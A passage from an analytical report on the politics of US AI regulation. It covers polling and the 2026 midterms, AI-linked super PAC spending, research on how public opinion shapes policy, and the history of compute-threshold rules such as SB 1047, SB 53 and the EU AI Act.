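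Congress could combine the two causes by allowing large new data centers only for developers that meet safety standards. In AIPI's survey, voters preferred a similar option to a local ban by 47% to 38%. Lawmakers would still have to decide which developers the standards covered, and AIPI did not ask voters how to do that.

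## Do voters care enough to reward or punish politicians?

AI was a secondary issue for most American voters in the 2026 midterm elections, though it mattered more to them than in earlier years. Some candidates may have lost votes by welcoming data centers, but there is much less evidence that any lost votes by opposing safety rules for AI developers.

### Where AI ranks among other issues

How much voters appear to care about AI depends heavily on whether they have to choose between issues. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, required 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts to pick the one issue that Congress should make its top priority (*Navigating the Battlefield Toplines*, 2026). NBC News asked voters to name the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

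Other pollsters let people rate each issue separately. In a Pew survey, registered voters rated 16 issues (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). AP-NORC asked voters to rate possible priorities for the next Congress (KSAT, 2026, *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress*).

| Poll | Month (2026) | What voters did | Result for AI | Another issue in the same poll |
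|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | May | Picked one top priority for Congress | 1% | Conflict with Iran, 2% |
| NBC News, reported by Reason | October | Named the most important issue | 3% (AI data centers) | Cost of living, the most common answer |
| Pew, reported by Hartig | October | Rated how important each issue was to their vote | 44% "very important" | Economy, 84% |
| AP-NORC, reported by KSAT | October | Rated priorities for the next Congress | About 40% (new AI laws) | Cost of living, about 80% |

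The difference between 1% and 44% is mostly due to the method, since people who pick one issue have to leave out their second choice. For example, only 2% of voters in Navigator's May poll put the Iran conflict first, but about seven in ten voters in AP-NORC's October poll wanted Congress to make ending the war a high priority. Some of that difference may be a real change, but most people who care about an issue will not put it first.

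Ratings are therefore more useful for comparing issues than for estimating how many people will base their vote on one. AI came 11th of the 16 issues in the Pew survey. In the AP-NORC poll, new AI laws were about as high a priority as investigating the Trump administration, and the share of voters who gave them high priority was about half the share for the cost of living.

Pollsters can also let people answer in their own words, which avoids reminding them of issues they would not have thought of. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reports what voters said in July they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. The leading answers ranged from economic issues, at 29%, to foreign policy and Trump, at 4% each. AI was not among them, so probably no more than 4% of voters mentioned it.

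Reason argues that such low figures understate the importance of data centers, because voters' main worry about them is higher electricity prices, and they may therefore answer "cost of living". That is plausible, but voters can want cheaper electricity without wanting a safety rule.

Safety concerns also rank low among worries about technology. Whittaker reports that in Third Way's July survey, voters placed both the pace of AI development and data centers in the bottom half of their concerns, and ranked children falling victim to online predators first. This helps explain how 84% could support safety standards for the most powerful models while few of them treated the issue as urgent. But "the pace of AI development" is abstract, and voters might have ranked a specific danger, such as an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, much higher.

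AI has become more important to voters, but from a low starting point. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works with Democrats, ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January and found that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. Pew ranked AI 11th of 16 issues in October, which is only slightly higher relative to the length of the list. The two lists also contained different issues, so the ranks can't show whether the rise continued.

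According to Hartig, 54% of people supporting Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those supporting Republicans. But by July, Pew had found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 22% agreed with the Democrats and 23% with the Republicans. Even people who care about AI will find it hard to reward a party if they don't think either one shares their view.

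### What the exit poll measured

The most striking evidence that AI mattered comes from NBC News' exit poll. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. That same autumn, only 3% told NBC that AI data centers were the country's most important issue.

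News reports differ on the subject of the exit poll question. Nazzaro and Frazin write "data centers" and Reason writes "AI data centers", but Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives it as "AI and data centers". A question about AI data centers mainly concerns buildings, while one about AI and data centers joins two issues, so a voter angry about a local construction project could give the same answer as one worried about AI-designed weapons. Either way, we can't work out how many voters cared about AI safety.

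CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. American networks have often shared exit poll interviews, so this may not be independent confirmation.

The larger problem is that people are poor judges of what influenced their vote. Many choose a party long before the campaign, and when an interviewer later mentions an issue they feel strongly about, they may call it a factor. An issue influences an election only if some people would have voted differently, or stayed at home, without it. According to CBS News, most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Their opposition, even if sincere, evidently didn't change most of their votes.

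Voters put other issues ahead of AI when they had to choose. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for all remaining issues combined.

### Did data centers help the Democrats?

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and voters who opposed local data centers had favored Democrats over Republicans before the election. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 48% of these opponents planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican.

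Much of that lead is to be expected, since 76% of Democrats but only 52% of Republicans opposed data centers. The researchers still found a link between opposition and voting Democratic after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But people's voting plans could have influenced their views on data centers, rather than the reverse. President Trump's repeated praise for data centers gave people who already planned to vote against his party another reason to dislike the centers.

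Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) claims that the members of Congress most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose. Its scorecard rates each member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had booster scores. That count doesn't show whether boosters lost more often than other Republicans. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers, so many of those who kept their seats were probably boosters too. To test the claim, Newsweek would have to compare how often boosters and other Republicans lost in equally competitive seats.

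Some evidence suggests that the issue did not help. Reason cites Dave Vorland's analysis of campaign advertising, which found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason argues that this happened because many Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats with less to attack. Democrats may also have featured data centers more often in difficult races. Unless the analysis accounted for how each area normally votes, it can't show that the ads reduced support for the candidates who ran them.

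Direct votes on data centers gave much clearer results. Voters backed restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Talking Points Memo. Free Press Journal identifies the exception as a measure in Harwood, North Dakota. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. These votes show that opposition is strong enough to win when data centers are the only subject, at least in places where people cared enough to put the issue on the ballot.

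### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily to influence AI policy. A super PAC is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate its spending with candidates. Public First, which is unrelated to the polling firm of the same name, wants stricter AI rules and has backing from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

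NDTV Profit gives these totals shortly after the election:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 | 41 |
| Share who won | 59% | 85% |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided in that count, so its final total is between 41 and 43. One of the two was Mississippi's Senate race, where it backed the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith.

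The spending figures are uncertain, partly because Public First supplied its own. They add up to at least $117 million, but *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker may have left out state races and spending that did not support or oppose a particular candidate.

A high win rate doesn't show that a group influenced elections, because it may have backed candidates who were going to win anyway. To estimate its influence, we would add up each candidate's chance of winning without its help and subtract the total from the number who won. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 98% chance each and 8 with a 50% chance each should expect about 43 winners even if its money had no effect. A group that backed 17 candidates with even chances should expect 8 or 9 winners, but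 if the races were independent, it would get 10 or more by luck about 30% of the time.

Leading the Future's real choices resembled the first example. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal records for both networks in late October and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, where parties choose their candidates, including $21.3 million on a single race in New York.

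Spending in safe seats can still buy goodwill from candidates who will soon vote on AI bills. But they don't always adopt their backers' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he later supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails".

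### Three races

The New York race was the June Democratic primary in the 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law on frontier models. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so this was not a defeat for AI regulation. Voters who cared about it had at least two acceptable candidates and could choose between them on other grounds, such as experience, endorsements or views on housing. Bores also had almost twice as much super PAC money on his side as against him. The attacks may have hurt him, but he might have lost anyway, and so much outside support may have put off voters who dislike outside money.

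The race had clearer effects on the donors. Many OpenAI employees objected to Leading the Future's role, and Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Sledge suggests that the race led the industry to avoid attention during the general election.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and a later California law on frontier models, won a seat in the House with Public First's help. His victory shows that a politician can lead on AI regulation, make enemies in the industry and still advance, but not that his work on AI helped him win. He had represented San Francisco in the state senate for almost ten years and was already well known for his work on housing. Because the city is strongly Democratic, Republican opposition didn't threaten his seat.

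Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado is a slightly better test. He also helped write a state AI law and had support from Public First, but he won a competitive seat from Gabe Evans, a Republican with a booster score. However, many other Republicans lost competitive seats that night, some to opponents who were not known for work on AI.

Senator Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina, which normally votes Republican, was one of the biggest surprises of the election. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing her, by Stan's count, and her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Her loss suggests that links to the AI industry can damage a candidate.

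But Andrews' advertisements combined several complaints. According to Newsweek, they portrayed Graham as a puppet of the president who cared more about his data center than about the cost of living. Voters could have responded to the attack on Trump or the reference to prices without having an opinion on AI. The swing against Republicans was also large nationwide.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development" but announced a halt to new data center permits during the campaign. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate, also turned against data centers. Both lost. Voters may not have believed them, and Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his halt was "in name only". But if data centers had been the main reason Republicans lost, publicly changing position should have helped somewhat. Prices and Trump's unpopularity probably mattered more.

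### What politicians may do next

Politicians respond to what they think voters care about. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% placed AI and data centers among the three issues that would be most important to voters this year, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

The election will probably change that view. Several Republicans suddenly dropped their support for data centers during the campaign, which is hard to explain unless they expected to lose votes. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In a syndicated story published by NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at a progressive advocacy group, predicted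 that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. He has an interest in saying so, but politicians may draw the same conclusion whether or not AI decided any race.

Much of this pressure concerns data centers, and legislators can respond to it with zoning rules or electricity charges. Politicians expressed more general support for regulating AI models. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of Public First's top beneficiaries, promised rules for chatbots and federal "transparency, accountability, and technical standards". Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom the group also backed, has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

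No major campaign appears to have made an issue of compute thresholds, although Bores and Wiener both wrote laws that use them. A candidate may have discussed them at a little-noticed local event, but there is no sign that voters rewarded or punished anyone for a position on them. New members who promised "guardrails" can therefore vote for or against a compute threshold without breaking a promise.

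## How often does majority support become law?

Majority support makes a law more likely, but most proposals for change that a majority supports still fail. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US federal policy that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. Changes favoured by 80% of the public took place within four years about 43% of the time, compared with about 30% for changes favoured by only a narrow majority.

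Support for regulating powerful AI is usually between those two levels when a poll mentions the objections. The record therefore suggests that a federal law is somewhat less likely than not, before considering anything specific to AI.

### Opinion and policy over time

Political scientists measure the public's influence in two ways. A government is responsive if it adopts a policy more often when more people want it. It is congruent if its policy matches what the majority wants. A government can be responsive without usually being congruent. If it adopted 10% of proposals with 60% support and 40% of those with 80% support, it would be responding to opinion, but most of these proposals would fail despite having majority support.

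Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, found 357 significant shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy then moved in the same direction in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22% and stayed the same in 33%. Where policy changed after opinion had shifted by 20 points or more, it moved in the same direction as opinion about 90% of the time. They conclude that opinion often causes policy, and affects it more than policy affects opinion.

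This finding is of limited help to AI campaigners because it concerns shifts in opinion, and support for AI regulation has been high but fairly steady since 2023.

Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) combined the results of 30 studies. Public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests, and the effect was substantial in at least a third. The effect was stronger on salient issues and stayed strong when researchers accounted for interest groups and parties.

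Those studies probably overstate the public's influence, because researchers need polls and pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news. *Democracy's Denominator* starts instead from hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and finds little or no relationship between public opinion and outcomes. In a later book, *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, Burstein suggests that politics may be less a battle between the public and organised interests than a struggle for attention.

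Congress does seem to focus more on issues the public considers important. *Who Leads?*, a study of legislators' social media posts, cites earlier research which found that when more Americans named the economy, health or the environment as the country's most important problem, Congress held a larger share of its hearings on that issue. AI still ranks low in such surveys, so a popular AI bill could fail simply because Congress spends its time on other issues.

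### A coin toss in the states

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion on 39 policies in each of the fifty states and compared it with state policy. States were more likely to adopt policies with more support, but policy matched the majority's view only 48% of the time. They matched more often on issues that newspapers covered heavily, and in states with term limits or more professional legislatures.

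Majority opinion also prevails somewhat more often on high-profile issues elsewhere. In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka examined ten such issues and found that states had chosen the majority's preferred policy 59% of the time, 9 percentage points more than random choice would produce.

Matsusaka (2024) also compared legislators' votes with opinion in their own districts. He used 32 laws that citizens in nine states had challenged by referendum, and measured district opinion by the referendum results instead of polls. Legislators had sided with the district majority in 66% of 4,094 votes. These laws were controversial enough for people to collect signatures against them, which should have made legislators more careful. But campaigners prefer to challenge laws they expect to defeat, so the sample may contain unusually many unpopular laws.

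*Democratic deficit on salient issues*, which follows up Lax and Phillips with newer data on seven health and immigration policies, finds that states were also more likely to bring a policy into line with public opinion when the majority was large. A bill on frontier models would therefore have a better chance of becoming law if its support stayed near 70%, but the fight over SB 1047 suggests that the margin narrows once voters hear who is on each side.

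### Whose support counts

Gilens and Page's better-known result is more pessimistic. They estimated the separate influence of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups on the same 1,779 proposals. Going from the lowest to the highest level of support among the affluent raised the estimated probability of adoption by 76 percentage points. Going from strong opposition to strong support among interest groups raised it by 56 points. The equivalent change among middle-income citizens raised it by 3 points, indistinguishable from zero.

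"Affluent" here means people at the 90th income percentile, where a family earned just over $155,000 in 2022. Their views correlated with those of middle-income people at 0.78, so relatively few proposals could show which group had more influence. The model explained only about 7% of the variation in the proposals' outcomes.

*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, used a simpler test. Majorities of affluent and middle-income people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. The sampling margin on 185 cases is about 7 points, so that difference could easily be chance.

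Bashir (2015) tested the statistical model itself on simulated data in which he knew how much influence each group had, and found that it tended to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens. Gilens, in *Simulating representation*, disputed the details of the simulation. He also recalculated the uncertainty of the original estimates from 2,000 random resamples of the data and got almost exactly the published figures. This answers the concern that the estimates were unstable, but it doesn't rule out a consistent bias, which resampling would reproduce each time.

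Peter Enns made a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. He argues that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Two groups can differ in how much they like a proposal and still rank proposals in much the same order. In *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns adds that Gilens's claim that the affluent have an advantage rests on 5.1% of his data. If the middle class had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different.

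In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens replied that democracy requires more than people often getting what they want, because that alone does not mean they have influence. If middle-income people win only when the affluent happen to agree with them, they will lose when the affluent stop agreeing.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, has since argued that looking only at proposals on which income groups differ produces Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each of two groups disappears when we combine them. Consider these invented figures:

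| | Middle-income support | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals the affluent like more | 20% | 30% |
| | 40% | 40% |
| Proposals the middle likes more | 60% | 25% |
| | 80% | 35% |

Within each pair, the proposal with more middle-income support is more likely to become law. But a straight line fitted to all four points is flat, so a researcher who saw only that line would conclude that middle-income opinion made no difference. The example is also consistent with affluent influence, because proposals the affluent like become law more often than middle-income support alone would predict.

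The dispute matters less for AI than for taxes, because richer and poorer people mostly agree about AI, although the well-off were somewhat less cautious in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. The result on interest groups is more relevant, and the critics' case is mainly about income rather than this result. In the Gilens and Page data, 16% of proposals that the groups strongly opposed became policy, compared with 47% of those they strongly favoured.

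### Quiet politics

Business has a greater advantage on some issues than on others. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. These rules determine who can buy a company against its managers' wishes, so managers care a great deal about them, but almost no one else follows them. Managers' organisations usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power.

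Culpepper argues that politicians gain no votes by mastering takeover law, so they depend on people who already understand it, most of whom work for the companies concerned. These people sit on the expert committees that write the first draft of the rules, and journalists who cover the subject tend to repeat their account of the problem. Campaign donations can add to the companies' influence, but Culpepper's argument does not depend on them.

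The advantage shrinks when voters start to follow the issue. Executive pay is another technical subject that concerns managers closely, but it makes headlines, and politicians can gain votes by defying business over it. Expertise then has less influence, because a minister who follows the experts may lose votes at the next election.

Culpepper's cases do not show that business wins every quiet dispute. Managers were largely united on takeovers, whereas AI companies disagree about regulation. Some academics and nonprofits also know as much about training compute as the companies do, so officials can consult them too. But private-sector respondents were unenthusiastic about compute thresholds in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, so a committee made up mainly of company staff would probably write a weaker threshold, or none.

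### Demand falls when policy arrives

High demand for regulation may not last once a law passes. Christopher Wlezien compared voters to a thermostat in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995): they call for more heat when the room is too cold and stop when it warms up. In symbols,

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they think they have, and R is the extra amount they ask for. Wlezien tested the model on polls that asked Americans whether the government spent too little, too much or about the right amount in several areas. When defence spending went up, for example, fewer people said it was too low.

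Annenberg's question on AI regulation has the same form, so the 68% who said "too little" in the summer were describing R. Suppose they want 7 units of regulation and believe they have 2. If Congress passes a law that they see as adding 3 units, R falls from 5 to 2 even though nobody is less worried about AI. A poll taken a year later might then find much less demand for more regulation, and opponents could mistake this for a backlash. A serious accident could increase R by raising P*.

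The model works only if people notice the policy. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found the pattern mainly in areas that voters follow. Many voters would hear that Congress had passed an AI safety law, but very few would hear whether its threshold was 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A law that covers almost no models could therefore satisfy much of the same public demand as a strict one.

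### What politicians think voters want

Politicians can only respond to public opinion as they perceive it. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 to estimate their constituents' views. On nine issues, politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Republicans overestimated by more, even when compared with Democrats from the same district. One likely cause is that Republican citizens were contacting legislators more often at the time.

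Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed 101 senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) and found that they also made large errors in judging what constituents wanted. The errors were greater among staff who relied more on conservative and business groups. The sample is small, and staff who declined to answer may differ from those who responded, but the result fits what Broockman and Skovron found among legislators.

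If the same bias applies to AI, politicians will underestimate support for rules on developers, since opposing business regulation is usually the conservative position. The fights over data centers may have partly corrected this underestimate, although politicians mainly learned about electricity and water from them.

Experiments disagree about whether it helps to show politicians polls of their constituents. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal in 2008 and sent the local results to a random half of the state's representatives, who then voted more in line with their districts. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered 2,346 legislators a website with data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards. Legislators may find a poll about one imminent vote easier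 to use than a general guide to opinion, so local polls on a specific bill may be more useful than national surveys of concern about AI.

### Nine in ten, and still no law

The best-known failure of a popular American bill is the 2013 attempt to expand background checks on gun buyers. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Gallup found the next month that 91% of Americans favoured background checks for all gun sales. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending checks to sales at gun shows and over the internet. On April 17, 2013, senators voted 54 to 46 for their amendment, but it failed because it needed 60 votes.

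Although 91% supported the idea of background checks, by the time the Senate voted many people disliked or distrusted the bill that would have expanded them. When Gallup asked a few days later whether the Senate should have passed the measure, 65% said yes and 29% said no. In a Pew poll about the outcome, 47% were angry or disappointed and 39% were relieved or happy.

Ballot measures on similar laws had equally modest results. Washington State voters approved one with 59% in 2014. Nevada voters passed one in 2016 by less than one percentage point, and Maine voters rejected one the same day. By then, opponents had run full campaigns, whose effect a national poll question cannot reproduce.

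Opponents were also more committed. Pew found in 2013 that people who prioritised gun rights were far more likely than those who prioritised gun control to have donated to a group active on the issue. A senator from a rural state could expect a yes vote to anger opponents who would remember it, while supporters would have moved on to other concerns. Each rural state has as many Senate seats as California.

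An AI bill would face some of the same barriers:

| Barrier | Background checks in 2013 | A federal bill on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 60 votes in the Senate | Stopped the bill | Same requirement |
| The president | Obama campaigned for the bill | Trump opposes slowing AI and could veto it |
| Intense opposition among voters | Many gun owners, especially in rural states | No comparable group |
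| Organised opposition | The National Rifle Association, with money and millions of members | Well-funded, but some of the industry wants regulation |
| Fixed party positions | Largely fixed | Still unsettled |
| Constitutional objections | The right to bear arms | Possible free-speech claims, with little popular following |

The president is a bigger obstacle this time. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him, or 67 in the Senate if all 100 senators voted. Democratic control of Congress makes a vote on a bill more likely, but Democrats alone would fall far short of two-thirds.

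An AI bill's greatest advantage is that it faces no mass opposition. The National Rifle Association could threaten to turn senators' own constituents against them. Companies that train frontier models have no comparable bloc of voters, although super PACs can pay for advertisements about other issues. A senator who supports safety tests for those companies risks losing donors, but probably few votes.

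AI companies may also have a reason to bargain with Congress. Leading the Future's donors favour federal rules that override stricter state laws, and most Democrats will not agree to such rules unless they also impose some duties on developers. Gun-rights groups had no such reason to bargain in 2013, because they were content with existing law.

A popular proposal can still lead to a law after it fails. Congress passed a narrower gun law in June 2022, nine years after the earlier proposal failed and a month after another mass shooting, at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Among other things, the law required extra checks on buyers under 21, but it did not require universal background checks.

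### Two decisions, two predictions

A legislator who wants to regulate frontier models has to win an argument about whether to regulate them at all. Public support should help, because that decision is visible. Newspapers will report the vote, companies will advertise, and opponents will have to explain why they rejected safety tests.

A rough estimate based on the Gilens and Page figures gives a proposal with 70% support, about halfway between a narrow majority and 80%, a little under a 40% chance of being adopted within four years. A hostile president lowers that chance, while the lack of mass opposition and the industry's interest in a bargain raise it. A reasonable estimate for binding federal duties on frontier developers by the end of 2030 is about one in three, with most of that chance coming after Trump's term ends in January 2029. A major accident could bring the date forward. The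 estimate is uncertain because the underlying figures come from a period when the parties in Congress worked together more often. States are more likely to act, since most of their legislatures need only a simple majority.

Whether the law should define those models by compute gets much less public attention. National polls have not asked about it, the midterm campaigns ignored it, and a voter who wants safety tests has no obvious reason to care. On Culpepper's account, the outcome will depend mostly on who helps to write the bill. Another ten points of support for AI regulation would make a law more likely but would barely change the chance that it includes a compute threshold.

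The theory also suggests that companies which have accepted a law will dispute the level of its threshold, which computation counts towards it, whether to add a test of revenue or spending, and who may change the threshold later. A high threshold benefits small developers and any large company that expects to stay just below it. Developers that are certain to be covered have less reason to resist using compute as the measure, and may prefer a low threshold that also covers their competitors.

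These predictions could be wrong. If legislators changed a threshold because constituents complained, or candidates began to attack each other over 10^26 FLOP, the decision would no longer be quiet. Opponents might deliberately cause this by attacking the number as arbitrary.

Public attention is likely to be lowest after the law passes, when demand for regulation has fallen. But that is also when a computing threshold needs revising, as chips become cheaper and developers get more from each operation. The public may therefore have more influence over the first vote than over the later changes that determine which models the law still covers.

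## What happened to the compute rules proposed so far?

Compute thresholds are now law in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, though probably few voters have heard of them. Of two earlier American rules, President Trump revoked one and Governor Newsom vetoed the other, SB 1047, which had majority support in most polls. All three state laws use the same threshold as those two rules, 10^26 operations, but attach substantially different duties to it.

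### A presidential order and a European law

President Biden set the first American compute threshold on October 30, 2023, in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences. Owners of very large clusters of chips also had to report them.

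Biden adopted the rule without a vote in Congress by using powers in an existing law, the Defense Production Act, which also meant the rule could be revoked quickly. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation, but they did not mention the threshold. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office.

The European Union chose a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, for its AI Act of 2024. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy had argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on the threshold in closed talks the following month, and the European Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46. Much of the public debate had been about specific uses of AI, such as facial recognition by the police.

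Developers above the European threshold can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they meet their duties, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This gave the countries that wanted codes of conduct part of what they had asked for.

The EU's compute threshold is easier to change than the duties it triggers. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date. Parliament or the member governments can block such a change, but it doesn't require a new law. The Commission has not yet used this power to raise the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated July 27, 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

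### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 used the same compute threshold as Biden's executive order, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted, and added a cost condition. The final text, archived online in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model was also covered if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

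The cost condition would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model just above the compute threshold would have cost too little to be covered. If prices then halved, a developer could have used up to about 2.9 × 10^26 operations without being covered. A state agency was to revise the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million condition would have changed only with inflation.

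The duties were heavier than those in later laws. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. Companies that rented out large clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

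Under SB 1047, penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat could have reached 10% of the model's computing cost the first time and 30% after that. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million, not "a minimum of $10 million" as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* (2024) reports.

*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes the bill as the most controversial state AI bill at the time. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI argued that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. Anthropic gave it measured support after the legislature adopted some of the company's suggestions. Bengio and Hinton supported it, but Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, said it would "stifle innovation", partly because nobody would build on an open model that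 its developer might have to shut down.

Democrats were on both sides of the dispute. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, was a Democrat, and a mostly Democratic legislature passed it. But Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, criticised it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objects mainly to the bill's focus on model size. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He writes that the key question is whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation at all, or whether the state should assess a system's actual risks.

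He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on how people used a model. The bill would have applied "stringent standards" to even the most basic functions of a large system but exempted smaller systems that made critical decisions with sensitive data.

Newsom's point about small models is a good reason to add rules for them but a poor one for a veto, which left models of every size uncovered. He could have replied that SB 1047 would have been hard to extend to small models. The agency could have revised the computing threshold, but the bill's cost condition would still have excluded a dangerous model that cost $5 million to train. His complaint about use is an argument for a different kind of law, closer to the testing of AI for loans and hiring that the University of Maryland's respondents favoured.

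Two of his reasons have little to do with size. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI's capabilities and risks were developing. He also opened the message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he was thinking about the state's economy.

Newsom does not mention polls or what voters wanted. He refers to the public only as people the state should protect and the bill might mislead. He may still have considered public opinion, since even a governor who had studied the polls closely would probably have given policy reasons for his decision. He took care not to sound opposed to regulation. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and on the same day he announced that leading AI experts would help the state develop an alternative,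 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

### The same threshold, signed a year later

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 1047, so his objection to regulating by size was not absolute.

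The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows how much else had changed:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Money condition | Training cost above $100 million | Developer's yearly revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
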